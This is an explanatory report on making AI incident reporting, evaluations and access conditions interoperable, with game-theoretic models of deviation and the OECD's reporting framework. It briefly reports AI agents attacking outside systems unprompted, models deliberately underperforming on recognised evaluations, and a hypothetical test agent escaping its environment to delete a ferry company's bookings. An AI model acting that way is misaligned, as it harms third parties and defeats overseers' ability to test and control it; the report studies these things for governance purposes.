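# Interoperable rules for AI incident reporting, evaluation and access to high-risk systems

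## Incident reports, evaluations and access conditions: the basic ideas

Incident reporting, evaluation and access conditions are three ways of governing advanced AI. An incident report records something that went wrong with an AI system. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An access condition is a requirement someone must meet before testing, using, exporting or selling a system. Companies and governments have written their own versions of all three, which are often incompatible. Rule systems are interoperable when one can accept or use another's reports, test results or approvals, even if their rules are not identical.

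Interoperable rules could spare a developer that sells in ten countries from running ten sets of tests. A more ambitious aim is to ease the competitive pressure that discourages safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that institutions may favour stronger safeguards but fear losing ground to faster-moving rivals. They think shared evaluation practices, technical standards and incident reporting may help, depending on who takes part, how well they carry out the measures, and whether the measures reach the actors behind the hazard.

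### A delayed model

Suppose that Developer A finishes training a model in March. Its testers find that the model is much better at breaking into computer networks than they expected, and they ask for three months to build safeguards. Developer B has a similar model with the same problem and releases it in April. Customers who want such a model then sign contracts with B. By June, A has a safer model but fewer customers, and the hazard has been on the market since April. A's managers can foresee this in March. They might gladly take the three months if they knew that B would do the same, but otherwise they might take only three weeks.

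Safety work of this kind can delay research and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring alone takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A month later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety shortcomings, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. So companies do sometimes slow down even when others have not agreed to do the same.

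Their written policies nevertheless show how much they worry about rivals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once pledged to stop training if a model's capabilities far outstripped its safety research. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company concedes that this has not happened yet. OpenAI adopted a milder clause in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and say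 so publicly.

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a promise to delay a highly capable model until its protections match those of its competitors, provided it has "strong evidence" that all competitors at that level can make a strong case for the safety of their own models. In the same appendix, Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition holds. Shared reports and shared tests could supply that information.

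### Deviation by a company and by a state

Deviation means breaking a shared safety rule, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Developer B did not deviate when it competed in April, because no rule bound it. Suppose A and B had agreed to hold back any model above a certain hacking score until outside testers had tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. B would deviate if it released such a model before then, submitted a weakened version for the test, or concealed a break-in that its model carried out during training. A would at least know about an open deviation, but after a secret one it would keep following a rule that no longer protected anyone. Merely suspecting a secret deviation may be enough to make A stop following the rule.

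A state can break the rule directly, by running a military or government project that ignores it, or through its companies, by approving weak tests or withholding incident reports it had promised to share. Its motive is then more likely to be fear of a rival power than sales. Anthropic's chief executive shares that fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so some international agreement is probably necessary. They disagree about how long the safety work will take, but both assume that a state watches its rival before deciding how careful to be.

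The clauses in the Anthropic and OpenAI policies do not count as deviation, because each company announces in advance when it would change course. But if every developer has such a clause, one careless release can loosen several policies at once. In game theory, an assurance game is a situation in which each side prefers to keep a rule if it expects the other to keep it, and to break it otherwise.

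### Incident reports

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This is roughly the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and it covers harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two well-known public databases. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" in its definition, while the OECD's monitor uses a separate category, called hazards, for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

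An AI agent that manages drug orders in a hospital might enter ten times the right dose. This is an incident if the patient receives the dose and falls ill, and a near miss if a nurse notices in time. The agent's permission to change doses without a second check is a hazard under the OECD's definition, even when nothing goes wrong. Laws use narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act.

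Near misses matter because they offer warnings before anyone gets hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle, and that the Basel II banking framework treats data on them as an input to risk management. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that AI has no widely adopted counterpart. But the more events a rule covers, the more reports companies must write and officials must read.

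A typical report gives the dates, the system involved, the likely cause and the people or things harmed. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template has an "end date" field but doesn't define it, so one company could enter the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped. Comparing the two entries would not show which company reacted faster. Some templates are designed to collect enough technical detail to work out causes, while others collect only enough to show that an event deserves investigation.

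Developers also cannot rely on their own logs alone to find incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms are so spread out that only the people affected will notice them.

### Evaluations

In an example evaluation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, testers ask novices to simulate core steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and measure how much the model raises the success rate. To use invented numbers, if 12 of 60 novices succeed without the model and 30 of 60 succeed with it, the success rates are 20% and 50%, so the model adds 30 percentage points.

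To interpret the figure of 30, an official in another country also needs to know the conditions that produced it, such as whether the novices were biology students, whether the testers switched off the model's refusals, and how long the participants had. A difference in any of these could change the figure considerably.

One possible approach is to use a single measure that every developer already has. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model that has completed only its first stage of training can compress the information in text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve.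 He values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing limits on it. One is that loss, by definition, does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss may differ greatly in what they can do for an attacker.

### Access to test, to use and to sell

Incident reports and test results have an effect only when someone acts on them. Access conditions provide a way to do so by allowing or restricting use of a system according to the evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its security controls after preliminary evaluations of its upcoming Astra model could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, meaning the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company later required a test of the model's alignment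 (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before its own staff could use it more widely, according to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. In both cases OpenAI ran the test, judged the result and controlled access itself, which gives a competitor little to rely on.

"Access" has three meanings in these debates, and a rule about one of them may do nothing about the others.

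- **Access to test** lets outsiders examine a model or the way a company builds it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, who would check that the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.
- **Access to use** decides who may work with a model, or with abilities that the developer withholds from most people. Anthropic's policy provides for trusted users whom it exempts from some of its automatic filters; a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might need this. Vetted access is the release of a model, or of its restricted abilities, only to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.
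- **Access to a market** is permission to sell a system in a country or to export it there. Of the three this is probably the strongest lever on a company, because losing a country's customers costs far more than losing a research partner.

A developer could give outside testers everything they ask for and still sell access to its model to anyone who can pay. A government could also allow a model onto its market while the developer restricts the model's most dangerous abilities to vetted users.

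### One test, two countries

Bicycle helmets show what it takes for evidence from one country to meet an access condition in another. A laboratory puts a helmet on a dummy head, drops both onto an anvil and measures a peak deceleration of 270 g, or 270 times the acceleration of gravity. Suppose Country X allows at most 250 g and Country Y at most 300 g.

If the two countries adopted identical rules, with the same limit and the same test procedure, they would agree on what makes a good helmet. But Y's officials would still not have to trust a result from X's laboratory, and they might repeat every test.

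Interoperable rules leave the limits unchanged, but both authorities accept the same drop test and the same form of report. The manufacturer pays for one test. Each authority applies its own law to the result, so Y admits the helmet and X refuses it.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one authority accepts another's tests or approvals as its own. This is a demanding form of interoperability, and its effects depend heavily on whether it covers tests or approvals. If country X must recognise country Y's approvals, it has to admit a helmet that Y has approved even if the helmet fails X's own limit. Manufacturers then have a reason to apply in Y first, and a government that wants their business has a reason to be lenient. For AI, such an agreement between a strict and a lax authority could reward the deviation it was meant to discourage. Countries can avoid that problem by sharing test results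 while keeping their own thresholds, although they still have to trust the laboratory that ran the tests.

Sienicki and Sienicki hold that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere. Anthropic asks countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. *Position* (2026) proposes a reusable, machine-readable document for each AI system, similar to a nutrition label. Third parties would confirm the information to discourage false statements.

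AI is a harder case than helmets, partly because deceleration means the same thing in both countries, while fairness may not. *Position* notes that one jurisdiction may ask for equal opportunity (qualified applicants from every group have the same chance of acceptance) and another for demographic parity (every group has the same acceptance rate). A label that gives only one of these figures is useless to the authority that requires the other, though the underlying counts might serve both. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) treats technical and regulatory interoperability as separate problems. The fairness example suggests why, since two authorities can exchange files perfectly and still disagree about what the files show. AI systems also change after testing, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that new tools or responsibilities may make the earlier findings incomplete.

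### How the three depend on each other

Developers can test only for failures they have thought of, and they learn about others from incidents. In the summer of 2026, without being asked to, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Until then OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. The incident and the worrying test result for Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack, together led the company to slow its training. A test result had also informed a decision about access.

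If Developer B can read a usable report of A's incident, it can also add the missing test before its own model fails in the same way. But A has little reason to publish an embarrassing report when B may keep its own failures secret. An authority can change that by making access conditional on reporting, so that a company that conceals incidents loses the right to sell its products or to use a restricted model.

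This works only if companies lose access for concealing incidents and can report them honestly without penalty, as under aviation's no-blame principle. If every reported incident leads to a loss of access, companies will learn to report nothing. The authority also needs a way to discover incidents that a developer has hidden. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be one. Another is the duty, which Lehane supports, to notify organisations whose security a model has breached without authorisation, since they could then come forward themselves. A foreign regulator may also hold a report of the same event, but it can expose the concealment only if the two authorities describe incidents similarly enough for someone to see that the reports match.

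## How shared rules change the payoff from deviating

Developers A and B have agreed to hold back models with high hacking scores until outside testers have finished. Each can comply or deviate. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first. All the numbers in this game are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a deviation is worth to an AI company.

| | B complies | B deviates |
|---|---|---|
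| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A deviates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both developers comply, they share a safer market and get 3 each. A developer that deviates alone takes the customers and gets 4, while its rival waits and gets 0. If both deviate, they again split the customers, but each risks a serious attack carried out with its model, so they get 2 each.

If nothing stops A from deviating, it does better by deviating whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B complies, and 2 instead of 0 if B deviates. B faces the same payoffs, so both deviate and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

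### Detection and loss of access

Let p be the probability that someone detects a deviation, and L the value of the access (to markets or restricted models) that the deviator then loses. Deviating lowers a developer's expected payoff by pL, to 4 − pL if it deviates alone and 2 − pL if both developers deviate.

- If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 − pL by deviating. Complying pays when pL is above 1.
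- If B deviates, A gets 0 by complying and 2 − pL by deviating. Complying pays only when pL is above 2.

The game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as pL is below 1. It becomes an assurance game when pL is between 1 and 2. When pL is above 2, complying is the best choice whatever the other player does.

| p | L | pL | Deviating if the rival complies (complying pays 3) | Deviating if the rival deviates (complying pays 0) | Result |
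|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Assurance game |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Complying is always best |

When L is 3, catching half of all deviations is enough to end the dilemma, though the developers still have to trust each other. If A thinks that B will comply with probability q, complying is worth 3q to A and deviating is worth 2 + 2q − pL. A therefore complies when q is above 2 − pL. When pL is 1.5, A must think there is at least a 50% chance that B will comply. When pL is 1.9, a 10% chance is enough.

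Incident reports and evaluations mainly affect p, and access conditions set L. Interoperable rules can raise both, because a deviator can lose customers in one country over evidence from another. Suppose Country X's market is worth 3 to a developer and Country Y's is worth 2. If only X acts on a finding, L is 3 and the developers are in an assurance game. If Y also acts on it, L is 5 and neither developer has a reason to deviate.

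### What incompatible rules cost

Now suppose the countries where A and B sell require different tests of the same safeguards, and the repeated work costs each complying developer 0.8. If both comply, they get 2.2 each instead of 3. A developer that complies alone gets −0.8. A developer that deviates skips the tests and avoids this cost.

With p = 0.5 and L = 3, the developers previously faced an assurance game. If the rival complies, deviating still yields 2.5, but complying now yields only 2.2. If the rival deviates, deviating yields 0.5 and complying yields −0.8. The developers are therefore back in a prisoner's dilemma, although detection and penalties haven't changed. Both thresholds for pL have risen by 0.8. It must now exceed 1.8 for complying to be better when the rival complies, and 2.8 for complying to be better whatever the rival does.

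Mutual recognition of test results removes the 0.8 and restores the assurance game. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the Basel Committee sets standards for banks without being a global regulator, while national supervisors apply those standards and rely on mutual recognition. Mehta proposes the same arrangement for AI, with a shared reporting format.

A developer that sends a weakened version of its model through every country's tests pays the same 0.8 for duplicate testing as a developer that complies. Removing the duplication would therefore save everyone money but wouldn't deter this kind of cheating.

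Repeated tests may also catch more deviators than a single test. Two independent tests that each catch a deviator 30% of the time will together catch it 51% of the time. If recognition replaces them with one such test, p falls from 0.51 to 0.3, and with a penalty L of 3, the expected penalty drops from about 1.5 to 0.9. That is too low to deter even developers who no longer pay for duplicated work. Countries that recognise each other's tests probably need to spend some of the savings on improving the remaining test.

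### The reporting dilemma

So far p has been a given in the model, but much of it depends on what companies report about themselves. A company that has had an incident can report it or hide it. Reporting brings a loss R, which covers staff time, bad publicity and whatever the authority does in response. A hidden incident comes out with probability d, and the company then incurs a penalty K for concealment. A company that weighs only these losses reports if R is less than d times K.

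Suppose reporting an incident costs a company R = 1, and hiding it costs K = 4 if it is discovered, which happens with probability d = 0.2. Hiding the incident then costs 0.8 on average, which is less than reporting it, so the company hides it. The authority could change this by raising the chance of discovery to 0.3, which makes hiding cost 1.2 on average, or by lowering the cost of reporting below 0.8.

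A third option, raising the penalty, can fail when the penalty is loss of access. An authority might withdraw a company's access after some honest reports, because the incident looks alarming, and always withdraw it after discovering concealment. Let a be the share of honest reports that lead to withdrawal, d the chance that concealment is discovered, and L the company's loss from withdrawal. Leaving other losses aside, the company's expected loss is aL if it reports the incident and dL if it hides it. It reports only if a is smaller than d, whatever the size of L, because a harsher penalty raises both expected losses in the same proportion.

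When the other costs of reporting and smaller sanctions are included, a harsher access penalty, L, can reduce the number of reports and so lower the chance of detecting deviations, p. Suppose that p is 0.5 when companies report freely and 0.2 when they don't. With L at 3, the expected penalty is 1.5. An authority raises L to 5 to bring the expected penalty to 2.5, but companies stop reporting freely and it falls to 0.2 × 5 = 1. With an expected penalty of 1, a developer gains nothing by complying, even if it is sure that its rival will.

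Protecting honest reporters, as aviation does, lowers R, but the protection can't cover everything. If A's report reveals that A released a model before the agreed tests, and the authority forgives that too, A can deviate and then confess without penalty. If the authority forgives only the incident, A will hide incidents that expose a deviation. Someone other than A's management, such as the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, has to detect those incidents. Anthropic plans to host some from several organisations, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These evaluators raise d whether or not the company reports, provided it can't choose what they see.

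### Where the temptation comes from

The game above assumes that a lone deviator earns 4. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which the temptation to deviate arises from the race itself. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, so a winner with safety 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

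If two teams have full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both teams take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

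One result counts against sharing evaluations. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader can see how close its rival is and cuts its safety level to the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.2, its precautions work only 20% of the time.

This doesn't refute the case for shared tests, because the model includes no authority, penalty or agreement to enforce. But it does suggest being careful about what rivals learn from the tests. Learning that B's safeguards held reassures A, while learning that B is two months behind may frighten it. The pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and then Kaplan published in late 2026 are the second kind of information, since they let each company follow the other's progress. One way to avoid this problem would be to give capability scores to an authority and only the verdict on safeguards to competitors,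 though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use a two-company table like the one above, with letters in place of numbers, to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. In the game here, a developer is more likely to comply if it trusts its rival more, if it loses less by complying alone, if mutual compliance has a payoff above 3, if deviating alone has a payoff below 4, and if mutual deviation has a payoff below 2. If developers who deviate are detected and lose access, both payoffs from deviation fall. Unlike a penalty, a customer who pays extra for a tested model raises the payoffs from compliance.

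Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from being early. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They also compare two industry self-regulation schemes, one run by American nuclear power operators and the other the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. A possible reason is that it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions, which makes L in the game much larger than under Responsible Care.

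They acknowledge that such tables leave out several complications. Being first may not be worth much in AI, which would reduce the gain from deviating. A company might underinvest in safety unintentionally, and there may be no clear line between keeping a vague agreement and breaking it. They also expect cooperation to be easier when companies interact repeatedly, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. This helps less if one leap in capability could decide the race.

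### When nobody stands above the players

Two rival powers have no authority above them that can punish both if both deviate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country that agree to pause frontier AI development while continuing safety research. In its example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, while the country that waits gets 0.6. The cheater is penalized only if the other country finds out in time and resumes racing, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

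Cheating gains 0.7 over cooperation if it works and loses 2.2 if the rival discovers it in time. It stops being attractive when the probability of detection reaches about 32% (0.7 divided by 2.2). Gan stresses that this threshold describes incentives. At 32%, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time, so a government that regards a single secret advance as intolerable would want far better monitoring.

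Monitoring costs money, and it gets more expensive as a pause goes on. Computing power keeps increasing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In the example, the follower needs 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start, but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors then have less time to detect the programme and must look harder. At the start, the necessary monitoring costs each country about 0.86, out of a gain from cooperation of 1.5. After two years it costs 1.8, and both countries would rather race. The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it were twice as expensive, neither country would sign. Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs are invented too, so the exact dates mean little. But the agreement lasts longer when monitoring is cheaper,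 which gives states a reason to want compatible tests and records, apart from saving companies money.

Even with good monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's model, because each country races if it expects the other to. In the two-developer game, a pL above 2 ruled out this equilibrium because the authority punished both deviators. When the only punishment is a return to racing, it cannot deter a country that is already racing.

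The speed of detection matters as well as its probability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into AI chips, assesses an agreement's stability by how much the first country to defect improves its chances of winning the race. According to the paper, near-real-time verification might leave a defector only hours to do something decisive. That lowers the payoff from deviating, the 3.2 in Gan's table, even if nobody imposes a penalty.

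### Treaties, clubs and certified countries

A state can also refuse to sign. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties. According to Gan's summary, he holds that treaties work when they are self-enforcing, meaning that their own terms give each state an interest in joining and complying. This matters because no world government will force states to do either. The usual example of success is the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and which nearly every country has joined.

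A country that stays out of a climate agreement still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts without paying for them. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "club" whose members cut emissions and charge a small tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, agreements without a penalty for outsiders either attracted few members or achieved very little, while modest tariffs could sustain a large club that made deep cuts.

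In the game, a club penalizes countries that openly refuse to join. Open refusal is easier to punish than secret cheating because detection is certain. With p at 1, an L of 3 is more than enough to make joining the better choice, but the same L does little to deter a hidden deviation with a 20% chance of discovery. AI clubs may lack one advantage that climate clubs have. Members of a climate club want outsiders' emissions to fall for reasons unrelated to who is ahead, while a country that leads in AI may be content to see a rival excluded.

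Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) turned these ideas into a detailed proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries that have adopted the agreed minimum rules and can enforce them, while national regulators would deal with the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. The proposal is modelled on existing bodies in civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

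Certifying countries has some advantages over certifying companies. Foreign inspectors don't need to enter a leading laboratory, which eases the fear that a rival will use inspections to steal technology. It also puts the burden on the government that is best placed to find out what its companies are doing. A small state without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. This would cost less than building an agency and give other states more confidence in the result.

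Some evidence supports the link to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects. They think a small group of states could start, and the value of the group's markets could draw in others.

The proposal leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. This exclusion makes agreement easier, but a government tempted to deviate could move the work into those programmes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear power or aviation, where existing bodies had an easier start.

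### Thresholds and how to get under them

Rules of this kind need a threshold, and developers can arrange to stay below it. Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example, that countries license models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations. They noted that a company might split its training between several data centres so that none of them appears to be training a large model.

Better methods can make such a threshold ineffective even if nobody cheats. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's law counts a model as a frontier model only above that figure. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure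 really bad news for proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power. If a dangerous model fits in a cluster that nobody monitors, p for that model is close to zero.

Tests of capability avoid this problem, but Mehta cites experiments in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on evaluations they recognised. An organisation can also hold a certificate that its practice doesn't match. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) reviewed research on certification and identified this as one of two common failures.

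All of this lowers p in the game without changing the written rule. If gaming cuts the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.2 while L stays at 3, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and A may not notice until B has released its model.

There are partial remedies. Mehta would replace most fixed triggers with requirements that increase gradually with a model's estimated risk, so that a company gains little by landing just below a line. A dangerous test result could still tighten the controls at once. He would also give outside testing more weight when the tester can see inside the model, provisionally counting an hour with full access as five hours through the public interface. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, studied audits of what companies use their chips for and concluded that a basic audit was not robust enough to verify a slowdown,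 but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. That would be accurate enough for the values of p used here, if companies let the auditors in.

### Exclusion also hurts the excluder

A country that shuts out a deviating developer loses access to a model that its hospitals and software companies may depend on, and that its competitors abroad will go on using. The developer knows this and may doubt that the country will ever exclude it. If it thinks the authority will follow through only half the time, it should halve pL. In the game, that lowers pL from 2.5 to 1.25, and the developers again need to trust each other.

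Gan considers the same question for states. A country that discovers a secret advance will resume racing only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and danger. In his example, the benefit is 1.2 and the cost is 0.8, so the threat to resume racing is believable, but not by a wide margin.

Trager and colleagues propose that a country be required to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. Normally, punishing a rule-breaker takes political effort, and each country hopes that another will make it. Under this arrangement, the punishment happens by default, and stopping it takes effort. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) calls this the "strong" form of enforcement. In the basic form, countries choose whether to impose restrictions.

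The strong form is harder to start, because governments must give up discretion in advance. It may also collapse more suddenly. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow until only the weaker version, or nothing, remained. A country with one of the largest markets therefore has a lot of power over the arrangement, and it is probably home to some of the developers the rules are meant to restrain.

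A smaller penalty could be more believable than a large one. Withdrawing access to one restricted ability, or suspending new sales while existing customers keep their service, harms the excluding country less. L is then lower, but the developer has more reason to expect the penalty.

### Does one market's rule reach the others?

Developers might not need a worldwide club if one large market could set the standard for everyone, which lawyers and political scientists call the Brussels effect. The usual example is the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Apple, Google and others adopted its privacy policies to keep their European customers. Trager and colleagues report effects on companies' policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries.

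It is disputed whether one market's AI rules will lead companies to follow them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that companies can vary their compliance by market more easily with AI rules than with the GDPR. To satisfy the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and after that they saved nothing by keeping a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere, with full risk assessments for European customers and the minimum documentation for others, because preparing two sets of documents costs little compared with building a model.

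If this is right, a strict market's access condition changes little beyond the documents that developers submit there. Developer A could submit excellent documents in Europe and lose nothing by selling a poorly protected model elsewhere, so L would be zero for the behaviour that matters.

According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI end up following its safety measures everywhere, because the measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market is expensive. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the model's training data and safety tuning, and if it can, the material can appear wherever people use the model.

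The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model, and thinks the EU could influence practice there if it specifies the requirements early enough. The remaining disagreement is about how much of frontier safety is part of the model itself. Training data, safety tuning and protection of the model's files against theft clearly are, and a developer that gets them right for Europe has got them right for everyone. Filters on a model's answers, checks on who is using it and the release date can all differ by country. For example, A could keep its model out of Europe until the tests are finished and sell it elsewhere months earlier.

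Schwab and colleagues also report the view of Anton Leicht, a critic of using smaller powers' laws to restrain frontier developers, that enforcing the EU's rules against these companies is politically fragile. He thinks technology rules could once spread abroad because few people were paying attention, and that this is no longer true of AI. A developer that can't cheaply split its model could also leave the European market. It will stay only if its European customers are worth more to it than the safeguards cost across all its markets.

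## A common incident report: the OECD framework and Singapore's proposed pilot

Before one country can act on another's incident report, its officials have to understand what the report describes. The OECD has gone furthest towards a common format. It set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023, then published definitions in May 2024 and a reporting framework in early 2025, neither of which is binding on governments.

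### Incidents and hazards

The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes both direct and indirect harm. It covers damage to health, critical infrastructure, property, communities and the environment, as well as violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights.

A hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to such harm, so the category includes both near misses and unsafe arrangements that have not yet caused trouble. In the hospital example, the wrong dose that the nurse catches and the agent's permission to change doses are both hazards, but only the wrong dose shows that the failure happens in practice.

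The OECD wants its definitions to help national systems work together, but it leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address. Two countries can therefore adopt the definitions and still collect reports of different events.

### The 29 fields

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 criteria from four existing systems: the OECD's AI classification scheme, its AI incident monitor, its product recall portal, and the independent AI Incident Database. It keeps ten criteria that appear in at least three of the four and adds 19 to fill gaps. Seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory.

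| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm (4) | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system wrongly |
| People and planet (3) | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; OECD principles involved |
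| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | None | Link to training data |
| AI model (3) | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| Task and output (2) | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other (3) | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

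So a complete report can leave out when and where the incident happened, which model was involved and who built it. This is sensible because anyone may file a report, and a customer often won't know which model a company uses. Perset and colleagues also expect some national systems to make more of the fields mandatory. But a regulator looking for a developer that has broken a rule needs the optional fields.

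Suppose Developer B is testing an unreleased agent. On 4 May the agent leaves its test environment, uses a stolen password to enter a foreign ferry company's booking system, and deletes two days of reservations. The ferry company restores them from a backup but pays €40,000 in refunds. Both companies then file reports and complete only the mandatory fields.

| Mandatory field | Ferry company's report | Developer B's report |
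|---|---|---|
| Title | Automated intruder deleted bookings | Agent exceeded its permissions in a test |
| Description | An intruder that behaved like an AI agent logged in and deleted two days of reservations. | An agent reached an outside system during a test. We stopped the test. |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause | Human error |
| Who is reporting | IT manager; affected stakeholder | Safety officer; works for the developer |
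| Supporting material | Login records | Summary of internal review |
| Severity | Incident | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Economic or property | Other: no confirmed harm |

Neither company has lied. B may not know about the refunds, and it blames the tester who left the network connection open. But an official who receives both reports has little reason to connect them, because the first doesn't name B and the second doesn't name the ferry company. The date, the country and the agent's version number would probably have been enough to match them. The menus only partly solve the problem, since the two companies chose different severity levels for the same event.

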